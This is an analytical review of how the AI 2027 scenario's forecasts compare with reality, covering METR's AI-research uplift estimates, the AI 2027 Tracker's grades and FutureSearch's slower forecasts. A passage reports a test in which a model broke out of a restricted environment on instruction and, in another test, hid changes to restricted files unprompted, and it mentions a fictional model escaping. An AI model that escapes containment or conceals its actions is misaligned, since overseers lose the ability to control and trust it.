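Taking 80% of the extra speed directly gives 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8x. Both methods give about 1.7x when applied to METR's more exact figure of 1.9x, so the choice between them matters little.

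### From overall progress to uplift

The 1.7x applies to AI progress as a whole, including the progress that comes from larger training runs. AI help for researchers doesn't make those grow faster, so it has to speed up the rest by more than 1.7x. If software research normally supplies a share $w$ of all progress and speeds up by a factor $s$, then the overall pace is

$$a = (1 - w) + w\,s$$

Doubling the overall pace takes a threefold speed-up in software research when $w$ is one half, and a 2.5-fold speed-up when $w$ is two thirds. Cotra (2026) considers this range reasonable in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

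Researchers must speed up by more than the research does, because they also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the speed-up in research is the square root of the speed-up in labour. Tripling the pace of research therefore requires people to work nine times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she gets a range of 4x to 9x. She then raises her guess to about 10x, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Anthropic staff had informally reported about 12x.

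The table applies these steps to several of METR's estimates. It sets $w$ to one half, fixes AI's share at 80%, and omits the adjustment for ideas getting harder to find. METR found the 1.4x when it included models from all developers.

| Overall pace | Part due to AI | Software research | Researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (low end) | 1.2x | 1.4x | 2.0x |
| 1.4x (all developers) | 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.6x |
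| 2x (main estimate) | 1.7x | 2.4x | 5.8x |
| 3x (high end) | 2.4x | 3.8x | 14x |

AI 2027 predicts that software research will run at 1.5x speed in early 2026, 1.9x by the end of the year and 3x in January 2027. Anthropic is therefore ahead of the forecast on METR's main estimate, while the field is some months behind it on the estimate from all developers' models.

### Five months ahead

Lifland and colleagues concluded that a 1.7x speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Five months after November 2026 is April 2027, one month after the Superhuman Coder arrives in the scenario.

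The simple conversion in the table gives a shorter lead of about two months. It turns an overall pace of 1.7x into 2.4x for software research, which the story reaches between the end of December and January. A five-month lead requires a different conversion. For example, if software research supplied only about a third of normal progress, even the 3x of January 2027 would produce an overall pace of 1.7x. The lead would also be longer if better algorithms took a few months to show up in finished models, a delay the authors had added to their forecasting model in August. Neither assumption is unreasonable, but the five-month figure is less certain than it sounds.

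The estimate was well above what the authors' model had predicted. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November 2026. The authors treated this mainly as a sign that the model was wrong, and looked for the fault without reaching strong conclusions. The mismatch is also some reason to doubt the estimate. When a noisy measurement is far from what a forecast predicted, the best guess usually lies between the two, and METR's range extends down to 1.3x.

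They also reran the August model and kept only the simulations that matched 1.7x. Among these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, three months away. Also requiring AI's contribution to have been 1.2x in May made the dates later, because the contribution had grown faster than that in most of the remaining simulations. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of those methods use Anthropic's benchmark scores, its staff's reports of their own productivity or its chart of how many research tasks AI can do, so they are not fully independent.

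All of the November post's authors thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Even Kokotajlo had previously given only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. The authors also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) arriving in 2027 at 35–65%. TED-AI is better than top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

The authors have not regraded the full list of predictions since August, so their grade for it is still 70–90%. They didn't revisit valuation, salience, security or China's nationalisation of AI research. In August, progress at 75% of the scenario's pace put reality about four months behind it after 16 months. In November, a single indicator was five months ahead of the scenario.

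The change is more striking because uplift had been the worst quantitative category in February and was still far behind in August. Some of the change may reflect real acceleration over the autumn, but the authors had also switched from estimating uplift through surveys and trials to inferring AI's contribution from the growth of one company's benchmark scores. Because the two methods gave such different results within three months, at least one of them is probably quite inaccurate.

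### Objections to the estimate

METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are among the redactions, according to Cotra, so outsiders can partly check the 1.9x figure but not the 80% figure. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

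METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The evaluators had access to the data, so their judgement carries some weight even where they can't show their reasons. But it is still a judgement, and AI Futures Project based its 1.7x figure on it.

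The public part of the evidence also depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks, with estimates ranging from 1.1x to 2.9x (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the 1.4x estimate from all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the measured change in pace may not be real.

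A related objection is that public models alone show little acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise an unchanged rate. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x and, in his view, ruled out that interpretation. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom he quotes, also replies that the acceleration becomes visible only when the unreleased models are included. That is a fair answer, but outside graders then depend on data that companies choose to share.

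The most detailed criticism comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. He had earlier written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, and changed his mind partly because of experimental compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but it did not rule out experimental compute. According to a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If the total is 2x, the other causes then need to supply only

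$$\frac{2}{1.24} \approx 1.6$$

Tadepalli thinks such an increase is very likely, since a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more compute. This is a good argument about what Anthropic should have done, but he has no figures for what it did. One could also say that AI indirectly caused any compute increase made for this reason. The distinction still matters for forecasting, because a company can move compute from other uses into experiments only until it runs out of compute to move. The resulting acceleration therefore wouldn't compound in the way the authors expect from AI.

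He also thinks the staff's reports of their own uplift, which came from informal Slack polls answered with emoji, are implausible. In his earlier explainer, an overall speed-up of about 1.6x from AI required a 7x speed-up in each researcher's work. He now calculates that at 7x, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. This assumes that making everyone $x$ times as fast is worth as much as having $x^2$ times as many people. At 7x, one forty-ninth of the researchers, or about 2%, could then do as much with the models as all of them could without.

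OpenAI had asked its researchers a question of this kind. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule this implies

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1 - 0.4}} \approx 1.3$$

or a speed-up of only 1.3x, which would make overall progress just 10–12% faster. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful coding model, so the answers leave out whatever it contributed. They also come from a different company. Tadepalli himself expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3x, though not by very much.

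His two alternatives together would not explain METR's main estimate of 2x. Multiplying 1.24 by 1.11 gives about 1.4x, which happens to match METR's figure for all developers. If his numbers are right, either METR's main estimate is too high or something else sped Anthropic up.

Google DeepMind's recent return to the frontier is further evidence for his view. If better internal models gave Anthropic and OpenAI a decisive advantage in research, a company with weaker ones should have struggled to catch up. He concedes that DeepMind probably still trails on internal models, which weakens the point considerably.

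His other main objection is that METR's findings cover only how much AI speeds up AI research. Many people with longer timelines accept that AI may soon automate that research, but expect progress beyond it to wait for things like data from other fields. This objection doesn't affect the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher, but it weakens the case for a 35–65% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027, since the authors' model treats TED-AI as one more milestone of AI research.

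Even the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher assumes that progress on well-specified tasks carries over to research, where success is often hard to define. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's tests of public models, including tests that required judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results don't rule out rapid improvement, and the companies' internal models may do better. But an AI that can replace a company's researchers must be good at deciding what is worth testing, and the ECI-style scores behind the 1.7x may be a poor measure of that skill.

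In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the authors' update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thinks the update came late. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. On this view, a good part of the jump between the August and November posts happened because forecasters had given little weight to the companies' own statements.

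## Forum checks and the independent AI 2027 Tracker

Readers of AI 2027 started grading it well before its authors did. In mid-July 2025, a reader called wingspan checked the only two numerical forecasts in the scenario's first chapter, which were 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks such as updating a spreadsheet. The best OSWorld score had risen only from 38% to 45%. wingspan guessed that both milestones might take twice as long as forecast, and that if the whole scenario slipped by the same factor, self-improving AI would arrive in 2029 instead of 2027. One of the scenario's co-authors mostly agreed, but said that "mid 2025" meant the end of August and thought such early data should shift people only slightly towards longer timelines.

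### Late by weeks

*Checking in on AI-2027*, the forum reader's six-month review from early October, was more favorable. It went through the scenario's claims in order and concluded that the August predictions had come true in September, "late by weeks, not months".

The reviewer accepted the description of AI agents because they were not widely used and could now make purchases on Shopify and Etsy, though not yet on DoorDash as in the story. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on OSWorld on 29 September, and an agent built on GPT-5 scored 70% four days later. Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified.

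The review also called it increasingly plausible that OpenAI had something like Agent-0, which is trained with 10²⁷ FLOP in the story. It cited an unreleased OpenAI model that had solved all 12 problems in a university programming contest. But a contest result is weak evidence of how much compute went into training, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later guessed that no company had used much more than GPT-4.5 did.

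Aaron Staley, a commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027*, disputed both benchmark results. The 82% came from running many attempts in parallel and using an internal scoring model to choose among them, while the public leaderboard, which gives every model the same setup, had stayed at about 75% since June. The reviewer replied that a benchmark measures capability, not cost, and that no amount of spending could have produced such a score before 2025. Staley answered that progress was slow even if such scores counted. They had risen by about two points a month since early 2025, compared with a forecast of three, and by only 1.8 points since May. At that recent rate, reaching 85% would take nearly seven more months.

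Staley's extrapolation held up well. In mid-2026, the maintainer of the AI 2027 Tracker website judged that models had plausibly crossed 85% about 10 to 12 months after the target date. If the target was the end of August, progress that was forecast to take five months had taken 15 to 17, about a third of the predicted pace.

The OSWorld forecast did much better. Staley noticed that the September result came from OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the test. An older Claude model scored 28% on the original and 36% on the repaired version, which made the new test look easier. But the score of OpenAI's Operator agent fell from 38% to 31%, and Staley withdrew the claim that progress was obviously slower than forecast. One way to allow for the change of test is to compare gains instead of scores. Scores on the new version rose 26 points, from 36% to 62%, and AI 2027 had forecast a rise of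 27 points on the old one. By that measure the forecast was about right, though the result came roughly a month late.

### How much a month's delay matters

Cole Wyeth, another commenter, objected to treating a month as a small error. August was only about four months after publication, so a delay until late September meant that progress had been 20–25% slower than forecast, and both scores were still short of their targets. The reviewer accepted the arithmetic and applied it to January 2027, when the story's events become extreme:

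$$21 \text{ months} \times 1.25 \approx 26 \text{ months}$$

That moves January to June 2027, which the reviewer didn't consider a drastic difference. Wyeth doubted that the same factor would apply to every later prediction.

Some delay was likely even if the authors had forecast well. Another commenter pointed out that a story built from the most likely duration of each step tends to predict events too early, because a step can take much longer than expected but can't take less than zero time. If ten steps each most likely take two months but average three, the story lasts 20 months, while the expected total is 30. A co-author replied that the team had worked this way only in part, and had also adjusted events to make the whole trajectory plausible.

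Wyeth's more important objection was that even a hardcore sceptic would hardly have predicted a larger error for 2025. One commenter who roughly accepted the label of hardcore sceptic agreed, and expected to disagree with the scenario only in early 2027, when Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. The SWE-bench forecast was also close to a simple trend line. A commenter on wingspan's post calculated that successive Claude Sonnet models had gained about 3.5 points a month, which would have given about 83% by the end of August. Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, made the same point when he linked to the review in Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that the early predictions mostly extended benchmark trends, while the later ones depend on a more controversial theory of recursive self-improvement.

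This limits how much anyone should learn from an early hit. Suppose a believer in the scenario had given a 2025 prediction a 70% chance and a sceptic had given it 60%. Someone who started out undecided between them should, after it comes true, believe the believer's view with probability

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.6} \approx 0.54$$

The reviewer wished that somebody had published a slower scenario with its own benchmark numbers, so that readers could compare the two.

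### How the tracker grades

The AI 2027 Tracker covers much more of the scenario. Its maintainer, who works on AI transformation in Hamburg and is not affiliated with the authors, extracted 53 predictions and gave each its own page. Each page contains the original claim, evidence for and against it, links to primary sources, and a status, with the reasons for it and what would change it.

AI agents search for new evidence and draft the updates. They did this monthly at first, then switched to weekly because the maintainer thought events were speeding up. The maintainer approves every status change by hand, and any status stronger than "emerging" requires explicit evidence. Readers can see when a verdict changed in the update histories on the pages.

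One person approves everything, so the standards are probably fairly consistent, but nobody has measured how often a second grader would choose the same labels. The agents could add their own bias, since a weekly search for news about a loosely worded prediction will nearly always find something that fits. The maintainer checks the verdicts against outside references where possible, including the AI 2027 authors' grades. This is sensible, but it makes agreement between the tracker and the authors weaker confirmation than agreement between two graders working separately.

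In April 2026 the labels stood as follows:

| Status | Number of predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

### Half right or seven-eighths right

The maintainer's headline figure combines the first three rows, counting 27 of all 53 predictions, or 51%, as holding up in April. This understates the scenario's accuracy because it treats the nine untestable predictions as failures.

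Counting only the predictions with a definite status gives a very different result:

$$\frac{14 + 3 + 10}{14 + 3 + 10 + 4} = \frac{27}{31} \approx 87\%$$

This is the success rate among predictions the maintainer was willing to give a definite verdict on. It probably overstates the scenario's accuracy, because a prediction that has only partly come true can be labeled "emerging" and left out of the calculation.

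A fairer score would exclude only the nine untestable predictions, leaving 44. Of these, 27 (61%) would be correct if none of the 13 emerging predictions come true, and 40 (91%) if all of them do. Most of the difference between the two headline figures therefore comes from these 13 predictions, which the maintainer had not yet decided.

The maintainer described the 51% as directionally in line with the AI Futures Project's 65%, but the two numbers measure different things. The 65% measures speed. If every event in a scenario arrived at half the predicted pace, a tracker would still eventually mark every prediction as confirmed.

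None of the six labels means "wrong". A prediction that misses its date is labelled "behind", and it can apparently still count as confirmed once the event happens. The maintainer wrote in mid-2026 that the OSWorld target looked "basically confirmed, just late". Under this rule, the confirmed share will tend to rise over time even if the forecasts were consistently too early. Some of AI 2027's claims, such as the one about the size of OpenBrain's lead, can be false without being late, and no label clearly fits those.

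The table is also hard to reconcile with the maintainer's statement that most of the scenario's capability predictions were running behind. Only four of the 53 predictions were labeled as behind. Unless the list contains fewer than eight capability predictions, some of the late ones must be under other labels. So the 87% can't be read as the share of predictions that arrived on time.

### Generous and harsh verdicts

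In the same mid-2026 discussion, a commenter asked which capability claims were behind schedule, since OSWorld, revenue and valuations seemed broadly on time. The maintainer conceded that the original statement should have been more precise, then listed four: the SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench tests, the speed-up of AI research and the size of training runs.

The verdict of "basically confirmed" on OSWorld is generous. AI 2027 predicted both a score and a date, and the verdict gives full credit for the score but little weight to the missed date. This does little harm here because the delay was about a month, but the same verdict on SWE-bench Verified would leave out most of what happened.

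The maintainer graded the prediction about RE-Bench, which tests AI on research engineering, much more harshly. The maintainer counted it as lagging because no clean published result had reached the target of 1.3, and reasonably refused to substitute METR's time horizons, which come from a different test. But if nobody has published a suitable result, "not yet testable" would describe the prediction better than "lagging".

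The verdict on training runs is harsh for a similar reason. The maintainer listed the 10²⁸ FLOP run as lagging while acknowledging that the scenario doesn't require it to finish until 2027. Public estimates were well below the path to that figure, so "behind" is a defensible forecast of the outcome, but the deadline had not passed.

The maintainer's view of the research speed-up is probably out of date. In mid-2026 there was still no clean public demonstration that AI made research 1.5 times as fast, the figure AI 2027 gives for early 2026. METR's November estimate for Anthropic implies a larger speed-up, although much of the evidence behind it is redacted.

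### Did risks arrive before capabilities?

According to the tracker's maintainer, the predicted capabilities were mostly late, while the safety, security and governance predictions were coming true on time or early, so the risks came before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, a web article that graded the scenario against models from February 2026, also concluded that the alignment problems had arrived first.

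The maintainer's main example is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's security testers reported that this model had found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, on its own, and that this ability was a side effect of training for code and reasoning. The maintainer matched this to Agent-2 in early 2027 and concluded that it had come about a year early. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had expected slower progress than AI 2027 predicted, made a similar comparison.

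The match to Agent-2 is good in some ways. In AI 2027, US officials take a keen interest in Agent-2 as a cyberwarfare tool in February 2027, because it is only slightly worse than the best human hackers and thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once. Finding thousands of flaws looks a lot like that. When the April table appeared, reality was about ten months ahead of this scene, so "about a year" overstates the lead only slightly.

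But the scenario already gives Agent-1 this side effect in late 2025, when the training that teaches the model to code and browse the web also makes it "a good hacker". By that description, Mythos Preview either came several months late or confirmed a prediction that earlier models had already fulfilled. The scale of the findings is closer to Agent-2, but the way the ability arose fits Agent-1 equally well. Agent-2 also triples the pace of algorithmic progress and might be able to survive on its own if it escaped. Finding zero-days doesn't show that Mythos Preview could do either.

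Finding flaws in software is also a capability, since a model needs to read code, work out how it could fail and test the idea. If the tracker filed Mythos Preview under capabilities, that category would gain one of its earliest successes and the risk category would lose its best example. The maintainer's explanation that the skill came from training for code and reasoning implies that the underlying capability arrived first, or at least at the same time. The lag was in particular benchmark scores and in proof that AI was speeding up research.

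A narrower version of the claim survives this objection. AI 2027 has near-expert hacking and a tripling of research speed arrive with the same model, but in reality the hacking seems to have come first. That order is plausible because a model can often check whether an attack works by running it, while judging which experiment is worth doing is much harder to automate. The order matters for policy because governments may face dangerous cyber capabilities before AI research has accelerated much.

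Whether the pattern holds across the other predictions depends partly on their wording, because loose wording makes it easier to find a match and to find it early. The SWE-bench Verified prediction gives a number, which a model can miss by ten points. The scenario also predicts that the Defense Department will "quietly but significantly" expand its contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026, but it gives no amount. The maintainer cited relations between the department and AI companies as another example of something happening early. Alignment is even harder to grade, and a commenter on the AI Futures Project's February scorecard argued that "aligned" is a claim rather than a measurement.

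The due dates also affect which timing errors a grader can see. In April 2026, a prediction for 2027 could be early, on track, emerging or untestable, but only a prediction whose date had passed, such as one for mid-2025, could be late. The two benchmark targets in the scenario's first chapter were due in 2025, while the hacking passage that the maintainer matched to Mythos Preview is set in 2027. Even if both kinds of prediction had the same spread of timing errors, someone grading in April would mostly see benchmarks that were late and risks that were early.

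The authors' August grades, published after the table, also weaken the pattern. The authors marked company security, China's nationalisation of AI research and public attention to AI as misses, and all three concern security and governance. To test the claim properly, someone would have to sort the 53 predictions into risks and capabilities before looking at the results, then compare only those whose deadlines had passed.

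## Outside forecasters who expected slower progress

FutureSearch had more at stake than the tracker's maintainer when it compared AI 2027 with reality, because it had published a slower forecast of its own. FutureSearch (2025), a startup that uses AI to help human forecasters, contributed to the scenario's supporting research. Its forecasters adapted Lifland and Jurkovic's model of when a Superhuman Coder would arrive. Their median was January 2032 using the model alone, and November 2033 after allowing for things the model left out.

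### Where the extra years came from

Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained the difference in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* (2025). The model has two stages. The first ends when an AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, where a task takes a skilled person about eight hours and 500 lines of code. All the forecasters roughly agreed on that date. The second stage is the time from there to an AI that can do all the coding in a real AI company, and here FutureSearch expected every obstacle to take longer:

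| Obstacle | Lifland and Jurkovic (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Making large changes to very large codebases | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| Working without feedback | 4.5 | 18.3 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.5 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 18.3 | 57.5 |

The biggest disagreement was about feedback. Companies train coding models with human ratings or automatic tests, but a real project often has neither, only a vague description of what somebody wants. Schwarz reasoned that if a task takes a person six months, researchers can hardly build and check an AI for it in much less time. The other forecasters relied on a trend of the price of running a model falling about fiftyfold a year, while FutureSearch expected closer to tenfold. FutureSearch thought the most likely unforeseen difficulty was coordination, since a team of agents has to decide who does which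 part and how to combine the results.

FutureSearch later summed up its view as Superhuman Coders taking "about 3x longer" than the other forecasters predicted. That fits the table, where 57.5 months is 3.1 times 18.3, though this ratio is rough because medians of separate stages can't strictly be added. It fits the final forecasts less well, since April 2025 to November 2033 is 8.6 years, less than twice the wait implied by Lifland's median of 2030.

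The reasons outside the model were that governments might intervene, a geopolitical crisis might interrupt the work, a leading company might have a setback, or companies might not prioritize Superhuman Coders. Schwarz wrote that these reasons added about a year, but the two medians are 22 months apart.

### Were the companies distracted?

In October 2025, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) tested the last of these reasons. AI 2027 requires at least one leading company to devote most of its resources to AI for its own internal use. FutureSearch had doubted that many would, because selling products to consumers was going so well, and it now checked five companies:

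- **Anthropic** was concentrating on speeding up its own research with coding agents, and used Claude Code extensively.
- **OpenAI** had moved strongly towards consumers with its Sora video app and shopping features, though it had also built a coding agent, Codex.
- **Google DeepMind** had not changed. It still emphasised fundamental research and invested heavily in its programmers' productivity.
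- **xAI** was working on the feed of the social network X and on AI companions, and its Grok 4 model was probably not speeding up its research at all.
- **Meta** was working on companions and advertising.

FutureSearch called this "(light)" evidence for its original view. Even that may be too generous, because the scenario needs only one such company and the list includes Anthropic, which FutureSearch named as the exception. FutureSearch answered that Anthropic was also the most safety-conscious of the five and so the most likely to slow down, and that Google was too large, slow and regulated to fill OpenBrain's role. But these are new reasons to expect delay, and OpenAI's video app isn't evidence for either. Commercial success and faster research can also go together, as they did with Claude Code, which Anthropic both used and sold. The acceleration METR found a year later was at Anthropic.

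The test also covered only a small part of the forecast. Commercial distraction was one of four reasons for the last year or two of delay, while the obstacles in the table account for more than three years. FutureSearch did not check whether agents had improved at handling large codebases or working without feedback. It recommended that technical readers look at the argument of AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had just told podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents would need about a decade and that the bottleneck was "actually making it work".

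FutureSearch also cited, as light evidence, that the other forecasters had moved towards its position. Kokotajlo's median had gone from 2028 to 2029, Lifland's was around 2032, and Jurkovic expected a wait of four years instead of three. FutureSearch warned that it had picked these quotations selectively and that they did not concern Superhuman Coders specifically. It also rightly conceded that if takeoff came in 2029 or 2032, the others would still have been closer to the truth. Another problem with using other people's forecasts as a test is that a forecaster can move a date because of a modelling error or a single study and then move it back, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did six months later.

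### What FutureSearch conceded after a year

Schwarz sounded much less comfortable in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, published in April 2026. A year earlier, AI 2027 had seemed farfetched to him, but now many of its details seemed "scarily close" to reality. He admitted that a story is hard to grade because he couldn't measure how many details were right or how close they came, so he set passages beside news reports without grading them.

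Schwarz's parallels vary a lot in quality. In AI 2027, the US Defense Department contracts directly with OpenBrain, and in July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. That is a good match, although Schwarz dates the passage to early 2026 and it is in the chapter on late 2026. He also compares the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused some of its demands, with a line in which "AI safety sympathizers" lose their jobs or influence in May 2027. This match is much looser, because the sympathizers in the story are individuals, and the government and OpenBrain are working closely together. Schwarz acknowledges both differences and thinks OpenAI's friendlier relations with the Pentagon are closer to the plot.

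For Claude Mythos Preview, Schwarz added a test in which researchers told the model to try to break out of a restricted environment. It combined four software flaws, reached the internet and emailed one of the researchers. Schwarz compared this with Agent-2, which might be able to escape and survive on its own, but said Mythos Preview had not reached that level. Because the researchers had asked for the escape, it shows only that the model was able to do it. In a separate test, the model hid its changes to restricted files without being told to, which is closer to the behaviour that worries people about Agent-2.

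Schwarz also matched Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations with January 2027 in the story, when OpenBrain keeps its model internal and lets only a small circle know about it. The match is only half right, because Anthropic held the model back from the public but announced it, published an evaluation and shared it with competitors such as Google and Microsoft.

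Schwarz moved his own median by only one year, from 2032 to 2031, and still thought it unlikely that a company would widely deploy Superhuman Coders by March 2027. It is unclear which forecast he was revising. FutureSearch's median inside the model was 2032, but its full forecast was November 2033, two to three years later than his new median. Either way, most of the disagreement with Lifland had gone, since Lifland's median was then mid-2030, though for the slightly easier Automated Coder milestone.

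He conceded more in his reasoning than in his date. The research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government friction that FutureSearch had predicted all seemed very real to him, but he asked, "will they really slow down development that much?" The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was a very clear case of government friction, yet Anthropic announced Mythos Preview within two months of the designation. The company had presumably started training the model before the dispute, so this is weak evidence about the longer-term effect. He did not repeat the company-by-company check.

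FutureSearch's most heavily weighted reason for expecting slower progress has held up best. In METR's November 2026 tests, models kept improving on tasks with checkable answers but did badly at designing useful evaluations, where success is hard to define.

### Do early matches favour an explosive future?

Schwarz took the parallels as a reason to expect more of the story to come true. Steve Newman thought such matches were much less informative, as he explained in *Is AI 2027 coming true?*, a spring 2026 essay on his blog Second Thoughts. He compared the explosive future of AI 2027 with a slower one he called "it's complicated". In the slower future, AI's results on benchmarks and in coding don't carry over easily to messier work, businesses adopt even useful systems slowly, and the world is too complex for any amount of intelligence to remove the need for trial and error. Newman argued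 that the two views make the same predictions until "strong AGI", very roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they and several *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. If so, a scorecard for 2025 and 2026 mostly grades developments that both camps expected.

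Lifland objected that Newman's claim, taken literally, meant no evidence could separate the two views before strong AGI, although much of the essay was an attempt to find some. Newman agreed that he had overstated the claim and changed the sentence to say that the views do not diverge "much". Lifland expected plenty of evidence to accumulate but none of it to be decisive, and worried that people would therefore not change their minds.

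They may both be right, because weak evidence can add up. In the earlier example, where believers gave a prediction a 70% chance and sceptics gave it 60%, one success moved an undecided reader only to 54%. Ten such successes out of ten, if they are independent, give

$$\frac{0.7^{10}}{0.7^{10} + 0.6^{10}} \approx 0.82$$

The main weakness of this evidence is that the predictions are not fully independent. Revenue, datacentres and benchmark scores all depend partly on the same investment boom, so ten correct predictions may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. A better test would use a question on which the two camps disagree more, such as whether AI that automates coding also speeds up the rest of AI research.

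One of Newman's readers thought his three conditions for the slower view were too loose, because all three could hold even if AI turned out to be far from a normal technology. This is a serious problem for anyone grading the slower view, which also makes fewer dated predictions.

Newman and Lifland also disagreed about revenue. When Newman mentioned that businesses find it hard to integrate AI, Lifland replied that such anecdotes should count for little against the "insane revenue trend". Newman accepted that about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic combined was extraordinary for such a young technology, but he thought it was very low for AI as capable as the benchmarks implied. His view is plausible, though nobody has a good way to calculate how much revenue a given benchmark score should produce.

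### The dispute over 17%

Newman's main numerical evidence was the authors' own grade for uplift in AI software research. He considered uplift the most important part of their forecast, and wrote that it was "only 17% of what they'd predicted at this point". He thought their headline figure of 65% mostly reflected measures like benchmark scores and datacentre construction, which are less directly related to what AI can do in the real world.

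Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments on Second Thoughts. Kokotajlo repeated the explanation from February, that the authors had started from too high an estimate of uplift. He said the slope of the line was similar to what they had expected but the whole line was lower, which he considered very different from progress being only 17% as fast as expected. Lifland gave the same explanation, added that uplift is an educated guess because nobody can observe it directly, and apologised in case the calculation had been unclear. But he also wrote that progress was "17% slower than we predicted", which would mean 83% as fast as predicted, rather than 17%.

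Invented figures of about the right size show how one set of estimates can produce such different grades. Both lines here rise by 0.024 a month:

| | April 2025 | February 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 1.24x | 1.48x | 0.24 |
| Revised estimate | 1.04x | 1.28x | 0.24 |

Measured from the original starting point, as the authors did it, the pace is

$$\frac{1.28 - 1.24}{1.48 - 1.24} \approx 0.17$$

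Measured from the revised starting point it is

$$\frac{1.28 - 1.04}{1.48 - 1.24} = 1$$

Uplift in February was 1.28x, or 86% of the forecast 1.48x. Newman's sentence can't be literally right, since 17% of 1.48x is 0.25x, which would mean AI had made research four times slower.

Lifland's "17% slower" is probably a slip. It would mean a pace of 0.83x, but AI Futures Project had written in February that its uplift estimates for the end of 2025 were close to its original estimates for the start of the scenario. On that description almost none of the predicted rise had happened, which fits 0.17x. The headline is a second check. In the rough reconstruction of the four February categories used above, replacing 0.17 with 0.83 raises the average from 0.65 to

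$$\frac{0.62 + 0.80 + 0.83 + 1.00}{4} \approx 0.81$$

and that is well outside the authors' range of 58–66%. So 17% was the pace as the authors calculated it, and Kokotajlo's point was that the calculation is misleading.

It matters a great deal for dates. In the example, the original line reaches 1.72x after 20 months and the lower line after about 28 months, a delay of about eight months. Someone who read 0.17x as a true pace would expect the line to take 20/0.17 months, or nearly ten years, to reach 1.72x.

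Kokotajlo's "similar" slope may be somewhat generous, however. If the slope was exactly right and the grade was still 17%, the authors must have lowered their starting estimate by 83% of the predicted rise. AI 2027 puts uplift at 1.5x in early 2026. If the forecast was a straight line and AI wasn't actually slowing research down in April 2025, the original starting estimate must then have been at least 1.23x. A figure of 1.13x came up in one forum discussion of the scenario. If the original estimate was closer to that, 17% of the predicted rise would bring uplift to only 1.19x. Even if uplift actually started at 1x, it would then have risen about half as fast as forecast.

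There is also no strong reason to measure uplift linearly. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts instead counted doublings of the part above 1x. By that method, the original forecast in the example contains one doubling, from 0.24 to 0.48. The revised estimate goes from 0.04 to 0.28, which is nearly three doublings, so progress was almost three times as fast as predicted. That result depends heavily on a tiny starting value that nobody measured. If uplift started at 1.08x instead of 1.04x, progress was only 1.8 times as fast as predicted.

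Newman replied that the figure had confused him. He said he should have contacted the authors before publishing, but had only built the essay around AI 2027 late in the writing. He inserted two marked corrections and promised a footnote on whether automating coding would soon lead to automating the other research skills. He also promised a note on how fast AI would progress after automating all of AI research, a question Lifland said he had missed.

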